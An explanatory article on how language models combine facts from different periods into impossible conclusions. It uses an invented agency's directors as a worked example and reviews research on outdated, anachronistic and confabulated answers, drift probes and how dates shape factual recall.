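# How language models draw chronologically impossible conclusions from dated facts

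## Facts that hold for a time, and how a model comes to know them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large amount of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and answer a question by producing a continuation of it, piece by piece. Many of the facts people ask about are true only for a period. Agencies change directors, legislatures amend laws, and doctors stop recommending treatments they once recommended. A model learns from text from all these periods, and its answers sometimes combine facts from different ones. Each fact may be correct for some date, while the conclusion describes something that could not have happened.

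### Dated facts and query times

Databases commonly store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Ana directs the agency", the agency is the subject, the directorship is the relation and Ana is the object. A dated fact has a fourth part, its validity interval, which is the period during which the fact is true. A collection of these four-part facts is called a temporal knowledge graph. An invented agency can serve as an example. It has had three directors, and in 2020 it merged with another body but kept its name and its director. To keep the arithmetic simple, every change of director falls on 1 January.

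| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agency | director | Ana | 2012 | 2018 |
| the agency | director | Ben | 2018 | 2023 |
| the agency | director | Chen | 2023 | still open |
| the agency | merged with | another body | 2020 | a single event |

"Chen directs the agency" describes a state that lasts for a time. The same sentence was false in 2022, became true in 2023 and will be false again when Chen leaves. "The agency merged in 2020" stays true because it describes a single event and gives its date.

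Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a study of how models represent facts that have since changed, put the idea into a formula. They fix a subject and a relation, and list the successive holders h₁, h₂ and so on with the start and end of each tenure. The correct answer at a date t is then:

a*(t) = hᵢ whenever startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

So the correct answer is a function of the date that stays constant through a tenure and changes at each handover. Because the interval excludes its end date, the new director holds the post on the day of a handover, and no day has two directors. For the agency, a*(2020) is Ben and a*(2026) is Chen. The function has no value while a post is vacant, and Elbadry and colleagues left out questions that fall in such gaps. They also left out changes of holder in the middle of a year. This makes sense for questions that name only a year,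 because if Ben had taken over in June 2018, "who directed the agency in 2018?" would have two right answers.

The date t in the formula is the query time, the date a question is about. Some questions state it, as in "Who directed the agency in 2020?" Others imply it. "Who directs the agency?" is about the day of asking, and "Who was director when the agency merged?" is about 2020, the year of the merger, which a reader has to find before answering. The query time may therefore be years from the day someone asks the question.

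How much a fact's dates matter depends on the relation. A person's birthplace never changes, a headquarters may stay in one city for decades, and a football coach may last a season. Treating a fact as timeless does no harm for a birthplace but soon gives wrong answers about a coach. For their test questions, Elbadry and colleagues chose four relations with frequent turnover (head of government, head coach, chair and owner) and took the dates of each tenure from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts.

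### What training leaves in a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The model learns facts as a by-product, so after processing enough text about the agency, it will predict "Ben" after "the director of the agency is". People call this ability, which is stored in the parameters, the model's memory. Training does not require the parameters to hold a table like the one above, with a start and an end beside each name.

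The training cutoff is the latest date represented in the training text. Suppose a model's cutoff is mid-2022. Its text then covers all of Ana's tenure, four and a half years of Ben's, and the merger. Chen's appointment came after the cutoff, so the text does not include it and the model cannot recall it.

The cutoff is less sharp in practice than a single date suggests. Anthropic publishes two dates for each Claude model. The training data cutoff marks how far the text runs, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" marks the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first date is July 2025 and the second is January 2025. Of the three models compared in Anthropic's *Models overview* in April 2026, two had a gap of five months and one had none. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training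 data has the least text about the last months before the cutoff. Reliability also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. A model may therefore know little about a minor agency even for periods long before the official cutoff.

Older text can also leave a model with two answers to the same question. Between 2012 and 2018, reporters, officials and the agency's own press office wrote sentences such as "Ana, who directs the agency, welcomed the decision". From 2018 they wrote the same kind of sentence about Ben. Few of these sentences include a date, because their first readers did not need one. All of them may end up in the training text, where each shifts the model's parameters slightly towards the name it contains, and the later ones do not delete the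 earlier ones. The name the model gives can depend on how often each name occurred, the wording of the question and any date in it.

That account is inferred from how training works, but models' answers fit it. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff, who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020. It answered Toshiba, but the correct answer was Sharp. A model that held the facts as they stood at its cutoff would have said Sharp. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also list outdated and conflicting information in the training text among the causes of hallucination.

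Hallucination is the general term for a model stating something false as if it were true, and Anthropic (2026) uses the word this way in its model reports. Current models still hallucinate. For its report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic asked the model factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones.

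The word "hallucination" covers errors with very different causes. Mohsin and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: mathematical limits on what any model can learn, defects in the training text, tests that reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt, and the randomness that helps a model write creatively. They also offer a proof that, for any list of models, every model on it must hallucinate. They define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. The proof is valid, but its "truth" is defined only to contradict the models, so it gives no reason to think that mistakes about directors and mergers are unavoidable. Those mistakes belong with the defects in the training text, and they include outdated,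 misdated and invented answers.

### Memory, retrieved text and reasoning steps

Instead of relying on its memory, a model can use retrieval, which fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input before it answers. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for software developers, describes how this works for Claude. The model either answers a question at once or produces a search query. Anthropic's servers run the search, and the results are added to the model's input alongside the question. The model may search several more times before it writes an answer with citations. In newer versions, it can also write a small program that filters the results first, so that only the relevant parts reach the input.

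According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on something recent or changeable, including facts about organisations and people that might have changed, and answers directly when the request draws on "established facts". The model itself decides which kind of fact it is dealing with before it sees any search results. The name of an agency's present director is clearly changeable, but the model could treat a 2020 merger as an established fact, so a single answer may take the director's name from the web and the merger from memory.

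Search results include the date a site was last updated, but that date doesn't show the period for which the page's statements hold. In Anthropic's sample output, a search for the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date returns a Wikipedia page updated on 30 April 2025, and the model reports from it that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916.

OpenAI's *Model guidance*, a 2026 guide to the model GPT-5.5, suggests that developers limit how much the model searches for ordinary questions. Under this limit, the model begins with one broad search, answers if the top results support the core of the request, and searches again only if something is missing, such as a required fact or date. The rule is sensible and saves money, but a model following it to research the agency could easily stop after finding one good page about Chen and one about the merger.

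Reasoning steps are the remaining source of an answer. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before answering. A step can contain a statement found neither in memory nor in any retrieved page, because the model derived it from earlier steps. Once written, the statement is part of the text that the model continues from, just as a retrieved page is.

A model's parameters don't change from day to day, so it also needs to be given the current date. One way to do this is through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is an example. The version of 9 November 2026 has a slot for the current date and time, and it gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It directs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking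 to someone from the current date. On current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, add that this may be outdated, and point to web search. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes the version for some chats with web search turned off and keeps the other versions private.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 also supplies a few facts from after the cutoff, and one of them has both a start and an end date. Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. A model told only about the suspension could keep reporting it after it had ended.

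OpenAI's guide, by contrast, advises developers to leave the current date out of their instructions because GPT-5.5 already has it in Coordinated Universal Time. It says to add a date only where the application needs a different reference date, such as the user's local date or the date on which a policy takes effect. The policy date functions as a query time. For example, an insurer's assistant handling a claim from March needs the terms that were in force in March, whatever today's date is.

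A model can reject a true statement about the present even when its input includes the correct date. When the programmer Simon Willison compared two of Anthropic's system prompts, he noticed that the one for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump is president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

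### Why Chen cannot have signed the merger

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks who signed the agency's merger. The assistant runs on the model with the mid-2022 cutoff and can search the web. It finds the agency's current website, and its reasoning trace runs:

> Chen directs the agency; the agency merged in 2020; so Chen signed the merger.

Both premises are true. The one about Chen must come from the website, since Chen took office after the cutoff, while the one about the merger may come from memory. The conclusion is impossible because Chen became director in 2023, about three years after the signing. The director in 2020 was Ben.

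The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not in the trace. The first, that the director signs the agency's mergers, is harmless and, in this example, correct. The second, that the current director was already in office when the merger was signed, is false.

Adding the dates exposes the gap. The website supports the claim that Chen is director in 2026, but the rule about signatures applies to whoever was director in 2020. The trace uses the 2026 director in place of the 2020 director, which is safe only if the same person held the post on both dates. Chen's validity interval begins in 2023, so it does not cover the merger. Without the dates, the argument is logically valid: the director is Chen, the agency merged, directors sign mergers, therefore Chen signed. This partly explains why the passage reads so well. A fact-checker who went through it sentence by sentence would find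 nothing wrong before the last clause.

The failed assumption is hard to notice because it is often true. The same reasoning would have given the right name if the agency had merged in 2024. If the question had been about where the agency had its headquarters at the time of the merger, today's city would probably have been the right answer.

A later cutoff would not fix the reasoning. With text up to 2026, the model could also have learned Chen's name, but inferring "signed" from "directs" would be just as unsound. The mid-2022 cutoff does not excuse the error either, because the training text covered all of 2020, and the same model might well answer Ben if asked directly who directed the agency that year. The missing step was to look up who directed the agency on the date of the merger.

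## Outdated, misdated and invented answers

The claim that Chen signed the merger puts a real director in office three years too early. A model can also name a director who has since left, or someone who never held the post. These errors look alike to a reader who doesn't know the right answer, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### Sorting the errors

An outdated answer was once true but no longer is. An anachronism belongs to a different period from the one the question is about, even though the model's training text covered the right period. A confabulation was never true. The table sorts some answers that the model with the mid-2022 cutoff gave in December 2026 without web search. Dana has never directed the agency.

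| Question | Answer given | Correct answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the agency? | Ben | Chen | outdated answer |
| Who directs the agency? | Ana | Chen | outdated answer |
| Who directed the agency in 2020? | Ana | Ben | anachronism |
| Who directed the agency in 2015? | Ben | Ana | anachronism |
| Who directed the agency in 2020? | Dana | Ben | confabulation |

The same wrong name can be a different kind of error depending on when a model's training text ends. A model whose training text ran to mid-2026 could have learned of Chen's appointment, so naming Ben as the current director would be an anachronism.

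Correcting an outdated answer requires newer information, from a search or further training. Correcting an anachronism requires the right date, because the model may well produce the correct name once the date is clear. A confabulation has to be replaced with an answer based on evidence, and if there is none, the model should say that it doesn't know. The wrong repair can replace one anachronism with another. If a developer tries to correct "Ana" in 2020 by having the model search for the agency's director, the search returns Chen. Refusing to answer can also be a mistake, since "Ben, as of mid-2022" is useful to someone who can check whether Ben is still the director.

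### Where existing taxonomies put them

Elbadry and colleagues criticize existing taxonomies of hallucination for grouping outdated and invented names together as "factual fabrication", and they cite *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The survey does group them, but as "entity errors", a type of "factual contradiction". Its example of an entity error is a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. It reserves "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify or that overreach. Ben in 2026, Ana in 2020 and Dana in any year would all be entity errors, so a developer can't tell from a count of entity errors whether to supply newer data, a date or a source.

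Other taxonomies include errors about time. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) defines an "outdatedness hallucination" as an answer that is wrong now but was correct in the past. Its example is a model trained on text from before 2021 that names Donald Trump as the present US president when the right answer was Joe Biden. (Since January 2025 the same answer has been correct again.) The definition is tied to the present, so it covers Ben in 2026 but not Ana in 2020. *HAD* (2025) classes "confusion between time periods" as an error of inference, along with confusion between people, and separates both from failures of recall and fabricated entities. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "temporal disorientation" under its own heading. Mohsin and colleagues, who classify by cause, put outdated facts under "temporal decay".

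The choice of categories affects what an experiment can find. In *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark's labels determine which distinctions count. If a benchmark gives every wrong name the same label, a good score on it doesn't show that the detector can identify the outdated ones.

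Belikova and Rykov also define factual accuracy relative to the state of the world at a particular time. Many answer keys ignore this. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, examined six popular question sets and found that about a tenth of the questions had answers that change. The share was 18 per cent in Natural Questions, whose key gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. Pletenev and colleagues listed Milan as the answer for 2025, but that also expired when the Games took place in February 2026. A model with current knowledge loses marks on such questions because its answers don't match the outdated key.

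### Six models and 1,342 facts

Elbadry and colleagues built a test to tell the errors apart. It has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question asks who held a post or owned an organisation in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The researchers tested six small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. A program compared each answer with the full list of holders in a copy of Wikidata from 27 April 2026.

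They say that a fact has "drifted" for a given model if the correct holder took over after that model's cutoff. Five classes follow from this and from the name the model gives:

- Stable-correct: the fact has not drifted and the answer is right.
- Anachronism: the fact has not drifted, but the model names someone who had left before the cutoff.
- Stale recall: the fact has drifted, and the model names someone who had left before the cutoff.
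- Obsolete-current: the fact has drifted, and the model names the person in office at the cutoff.
- Confabulation: the fact has drifted, and the model names someone who is not on the list at all.

These rules come from the paper's appendix, and the main text doesn't quite match them. The main text says a stale recall names a holder who "was correct during training", which most readers would take to mean the last holder the model could have learned about. For the agency, that would be Ben, but under the appendix's rules Ben is obsolete-current and Ana is the stale recall. The paper's examples follow the appendix. Llama-2, with its September 2022 cutoff, named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. This is a stale recall because Tuchel had left in 2020, two years before the cutoff. The model also named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, which is obsolete-current because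 Wolf was governor at the cutoff.

The rules also leave out a common kind of anachronism. If the model with the mid-2022 cutoff answers Ben when asked about 2015, it has projected the latest director in its training data back into Ana's tenure. The appendix assigns this error to a leftover class called "stable-confab", which apparently also holds invented names for facts that had not changed. Elbadry and colleagues use that class only to balance their training data, yet it contains 46 to 76 per cent of each model's answers. Their counts of anachronisms are therefore too low, possibly by a lot.

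| Model | Cutoff | Anachronism | Stale recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 130 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 279 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 335 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 252 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 545 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 362 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

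When a post had a new holder after the cutoff, every model gave a name missing from Wikidata's list more often than an outdated one. An unlisted name can still belong to a real person. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 answered Bilić, the name of a well-known Croatian coach, but the right answer was Jelavić. The count also depends on Wikidata being complete, because an outdated answer is counted as a confabulation if the former coach is missing from the club's list.

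### Detecting a changed fact inside the model

The main experiment looks for a sign of drift in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns such a list into a score:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the weights w and the constant b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If the score separates drifted from undrifted facts that were not used in the fitting, then the activations contain information related to drift, though the model may not use it. Elbadry and colleagues trained one probe per layer for each model on the activations at the first word of each answer.

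They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen drifted case scores higher than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Suppose three drifted cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two undrifted cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The drifted case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

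The probes initially had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, but the dates in the questions had helped them. A fact can drift only after the cutoff, so every question about a drifted fact names a late year, and a probe can score well just by detecting the year in the prompt. Elbadry and colleagues call this the calendar-token confound (a token is a word or part of a word). To control for it, they trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, and they tested them only on facts that hadn't appeared in the probes' training set. The AUROC fell by 0.07 on average, to between 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.95 for Llama-2. The layer where the probes worked best also changed in five of the six models, which suggests that the earlier probes had partly relied on a different signal.

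The control narrows the range of years but doesn't hold the year constant. For Llama-2, the remaining questions run from 2023 to 2026. A club is more likely to have replaced its 2022 coach by 2026 than by 2023, so the year is still a clue, though a weaker one.

A separate probe, trained to distinguish stale recall from confabulation, scored 0.89 to 0.99. Telling the two apart would be useful because an outdated name and an invented one need different fixes. However, some of these figures are based on very few cases. Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls, so a test set with a fifth of the facts would contain about four.

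### Why confidence is a poor guide

Most methods for catching hallucinations look for signs that a model is unsure. One sign is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Another is disagreement between several answers to the same question. On the post-cutoff questions, such methods had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54 for detecting drift, which is close to chance. Existing probes trained to predict correctness or uncertainty from the activations did little better, reaching at most 0.57.

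Models can give outdated answers with high confidence. Elbadry and colleagues found a mean entropy of 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. A detection threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55 per cent of stale recalls, and 31 per cent were given with more confidence than the median correct answer. Repeated sampling doesn't help either, because a model that has learned an old name well will give it every time.

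The paper goes further and argues that confidence-based methods must fail, because drift corresponds to a direction in activation space perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. A method that reads only those two therefore cannot detect it. The measured directions are close to perpendicular, but so are almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A second test removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations, and the drift probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.001. However, the same kind of removal also barely affected the probes for correctness and uncertainty, which the paper finds are related, so this test is weak evidence that drift is unrelated to them.

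Much of the failure has a simpler explanation. Low confidence suggests that an answer may be wrong, whereas the drift label records whether the fact has changed. These small models gave far more wrong answers than right ones even about facts that had not changed, so low confidence was common for both changed and unchanged facts and could not distinguish between them. Low confidence would be better evidence of a change in a model that usually gets unchanged facts right. The near-chance figures should not be applied to current large models without a new test, although the finding that many outdated answers are confident seems more likely to hold.

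Models are somewhat less confident about the kinds of facts that can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared fixed relations, such as a person's birthplace, with changeable ones, such as a footballer's team. The chat version of Llama-2 gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.88 for fixed relations with a single answer and 0.79 for changeable ones. Pletenev and colleagues tested eleven models on individual questions and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer changes over time.

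### Knowledge of a change, or of what tends to change

A model whose training text ends in mid-2022 has read nothing about Chen's appointment in 2023, so it is puzzling at first that the probe can detect the change of director from the model's activations.

They may only reflect how likely a change was. A model can learn from ordinary training text that football clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners, that an election is due, or that a director has already served a long time. A probe that picked up these cues would do well on facts it had never seen, without any information about what happened after the cutoff.

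Fierro and colleagues show that models represent whether a relation can change. They trained linear probes to tell changeable relations, such as a team's coach, from fixed ones, such as a person's birthplace, and tested them on relations left out of the training. When the fixed relations had several answers at once, such as a country's neighbours, the probes were right 74 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the wording of the questions. This distinction can't by itself explain the drift probe's results, because all four relations in the drift experiment are changeable. The drift probe must be detecting something finer than whether a relation can change.

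One of the paper's experiments also suggests that the probe may detect a post's tendency to change hands. Elbadry and colleagues computed a drift direction by a different method, from the average difference between stale and correct answers, and added it to the activations. The outdated name became less likely, and the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about the same. Because similar shifts appeared for correct and invented answers, they conclude that the direction encodes competition between possible holders "rather than staleness specifically". Posts with many rival names in the model's memory usually change hands often. The trained probe uses different weights, though, so the result may not apply to it.

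Their best argument that the probe detects something more is a test on pairs of models. They selected facts that changed between the cutoffs of an earlier and a later model, asked both models the same questions, and scored each with its own probe. Across twelve pairs, the earlier model received the higher probe score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of cases. In the seven pairs they describe in most detail, the later model's probe alone signalled drift in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. Since the questions were identical, they conclude that the probe reads the state of the model's knowledge and not some property of the question.

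The test rules out explanations in which both probes respond to a question in the same way. But each probe is different because it was trained on labels derived from its own model's cutoff. For example, one model might have a cutoff in mid-2022 and another in mid-2024, and both might be asked who directed the agency in 2023. A probe that only checked whether the year in the question falls after its model's cutoff would signal drift for the earlier model and not for the later one. It would pass the test with no information about the agency. Questions about years after both cutoffs would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

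Models do seem to encode an estimate of the current year that such a probe could use. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this estimate in two ways, by asking the model directly and by inferring the year from the verb tense it chose. For chat models, both estimates fell within a year of the cutoff of the data used in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. However, the two estimates rest on different mechanisms. Further training on shifted dates easily changed the year models gave when asked, but it moved the year implied by their tenses to the target in only one of eight models.

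The cutoffs are also less exact than their labels. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A model with a labelled cutoff of September 2022 may have been trained on some later text. If so, part of the signal would come from newer facts that the model has stored but does not produce.

The experiments show that the activations of these six models help to predict whether a fact has changed. They do not show that the models contain information about changes after their cutoffs, and the year, the type of post and its usual turnover could together account for most of the result. A fairly simple experiment would help to settle this by predicting drift from the year, the relation and the time the last known holder had already served, then comparing the result with the probes' average of 0.89. Elbadry and colleagues report no such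 comparison. They also leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current model.

### Deciding when to search

To decide whether to search the web, a system may only need to estimate that a director's name learned in 2022 is probably out of date by 2026. It can do this without knowing that Chen replaced Ben. Elbadry and colleagues state that using their drift signal to trigger retrieval gives about the same accuracy as uncertainty-based triggers, with fewer searches. They give no figures, so this remains a plausible idea. The probe also requires access to a model's activations, which, for a commercial model, only the developer has.

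The question alone can give a similar signal. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate questions with stable answers from questions whose answers change. Averaged over seven languages, it scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. They also recorded for which of 400 questions OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web. Its searches correlated at 0.66 or more with the human labels and with the classifier's predictions, but at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty.

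*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) replaces the two categories with twelve, based on how soon an answer is likely to change, the shortest being within an hour. It also marks whether the answer changes at a steady pace or depending on circumstances. A developer could decide when the model should search by comparing the expected time until an answer changes with the age of the model's training data. Four and a half years after the cutoff, the model would search if asked about a football coach but not about a birthplace. Any probe meant to make this decision should have to outperform that rule.

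Triggers of this kind are designed to catch outdated answers and tend to miss anachronisms. The answer to who directed the agency in 2020 doesn't change, so a classifier that works properly will label the question as stable and won't trigger a search, even if the model is about to answer Ana. The drift probe also tends to miss anachronisms. In all six models, its average score for them was on the same side of the threshold as its score for correct answers.

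## Two stored answers and the date that selects between them

Suppose the model with the mid-2022 cutoff answers "Ana" when someone asks who directs the agency, although the latest director in its training text was Ben. It may not have learned Ben's name well enough to produce it, or it may have learned both names but given Ana's a higher probability.

### A test for stored but unused answers

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call it parametric temporal conflict when a model has stored both answers but ranks the older one first. "Parametric" means that both answers are in the model's parameters, as opposed to a retrieved document. Their definition has two parts:

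P(older answer | question) > P(newer answer | question)

P(newer answer | question with date) ≫ P(older answer | question with date)

The model gives "Ana" a higher probability than "Ben" when asked who directs the agency, but gives "Ben" a much higher probability when asked "As of 2020, who was the director of the agency?" The date in the question always falls within the newer officeholder's tenure.

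A model that knows neither name could pass this test by accident, because one name must rank above the other even if both are very improbable. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a recovery filter, which keeps a record only if the model, given the date, assigns the newer name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5 per cent for each piece of the name. They treat records below that threshold as cases of missing knowledge.

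The researchers took 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairs and head coaches. Each earlier holder had to have served at least 180 days, so that people had time to write about them. The four models are base models, which predict text but haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two names, rather than letting them answer freely.

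| Model | Older name ahead without a date | Conflict, share of all records | Records that pass the filter | Conflict, share of those records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

### How much the conflict explains

In the first two columns, Llama put the older name ahead on 54 per cent of records but met both conditions on only 7.3 per cent, so conflict accounts for about one in seven of its outdated preferences. For the smallest Qwen model, it accounts for fewer than one in twenty. In the rest, the older name stayed ahead even when the question gave a date from the newer holder's tenure. The filter classes between 34 and 72 per cent of all records as missing knowledge, depending on the model. That boundary is somewhat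 arbitrary, since moving the threshold from −2 to −4 lowers Llama's conflict rate from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent, and a name that doesn't appear with one wording may appear with another. Still, models of this size often seem to lack the newer fact.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95 to 98 per cent of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. When the models reason before answering, the failures drop to 11 or 12 per cent. The paper examines how recall varies with how well known a fact is and the direction of the question, but not with when the fact held. If the result carries over to handovers, failure to recall stored facts would explain a larger share of errors in these larger, current models than in the four above.

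The conflict rates may be partly noise. Choosing at random between two names would favour the older one half the time, and the models are not far from that rate, so any change of wording would flip some records in each direction. The published figures allow a rough check. Adding the date raised the share of records on which Llama preferred the newer name from 46.0 to 50.5 per cent. Since 7.3 per cent of records flipped to the newer name, about 2.8 per cent must have flipped away from it. For the smallest Qwen model, 2.4 per cent flipped to the newer name and 1.9 per cent flipped away, so most of its conflicts could be chance. Llama's conflicts are harder to attribute to chance, partly because it shares 193 of them with Mistral, when chance alone would give 30 to 40.

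The benchmark pairs consecutive holders of a position, so the "newer" one may also have left long ago. One published record is the handover of the French presidency from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Neither name is the right answer to "Who is the head of state of France?" for a model trained on text from 2023, so ranking Sarkozy above Hollande is not the same as preferring a former president to the current one. The experiment measures which of two stored names the model ranks higher. Hossain and colleagues say that their rates do not estimate how often users would encounter the problem.

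### How a date reaches the answer

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model a date has its effect. They ran the model on the dated question and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the undated question, replaced the activations at the last position in a single layer with the recorded ones, and checked which name came first. Patching the most effective layer flipped 72 to 85 per cent of the conflicts to the newer name, while patching any of roughly the first 60 per cent of the layers had almost no effect.

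Hossain and colleagues conclude that the upper layers represent the preference, but it seems safer to conclude only that the model has selected a name by those layers. The model produces its answer at the last position, where the upper-layer activations already reflect most of the processing of the question. In Llama, patching is most effective at the last layer, where it is close to copying the answer across. The result therefore shows little about how the model selected the name.

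Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how information about the date moves through a model. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which should continue with Real Madrid, or with Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. A model passes information between positions in a text through attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones. Niwa and colleagues prevented one part of the prompt from attending to the year, in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right club fell.

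Blocking the footballer's name from the year did damage in the early and middle layers, and blocking the final position from it did so from the middle layers onward. Blocking the verb from it made little difference. The year therefore seems to reach the answer by two routes, one through the name and one directly to the final position.

On the subject route, the year changes how the model represents Ronaldo. When the researchers copied the activations at the end of his name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the probabilities of his other clubs barely changed. A general "2010" signal estimated from other people reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The model therefore seems to form something closer to "Ronaldo as of 2010" than to a name with a year attached.

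On the direct route, the final position picks up the year, but a preference for the right club appears only after the upper MLPs have processed it. (MLPs are the parts of each layer that transform the activations at each position separately.) Niwa and colleagues copied only this year signal from one prompt to the other, which restored 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the two clubs' scores. When they also held the final position's MLPs fixed, the signal restored almost none of the gap.

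The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. In three of the four models, the separate gains summed to within 5 per cent of the gain with both routes open, and in the fourth they fell 7 per cent short. For facts about public offices, 64 to 75 per cent of the combined effect came through the subject, compared with 20 to 46 per cent for facts about sports teams.

All of this describes successful recall, since Niwa and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right for at least two years with different answers. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in English, with the year always at the start. The position matters because each word can attend only to what precedes it. In "Who directed the agency in 2020?" the year comes after the agency, so information about the year cannot pass through the subject. Whether models make up for this in some other way is unknown, but it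 is easy to put the year first, as in "In 2020, who directed the agency?"

### Years that make no difference

A date can select between two answers only if the model has connected each answer with its period. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 721 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines that had changed. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2 and a large waist. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, which required a body mass index of 25 or more, but she is obese under its 2024 guideline, which also takes waist measurements into account.

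Changing only the year in the question should change the answer. But accuracy on the older guidelines was 25 to 54 per cent of accuracy on the newer ones. A model that ignored the year and always gave the newer advice would produce this kind of gap.

A second experiment used guidelines that had been revised exactly once. It tested whether the model agreed with the old advice and with the new advice for each year from 2000 to 2026. A model with the right dates would switch from the old advice to the new in the year of the revision.

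| Answers across the years | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New advice in every year | 13% | 22% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Old advice in every year | 0% | 5% | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Agrees with both in every year | 0% | 5% | 15% | 9% | 53% |
| Rejects both in every year | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Switches in the wrong year | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
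| Switches in the right year | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No consistent pattern | 78% | 64% | 49% | 58% | 35% |

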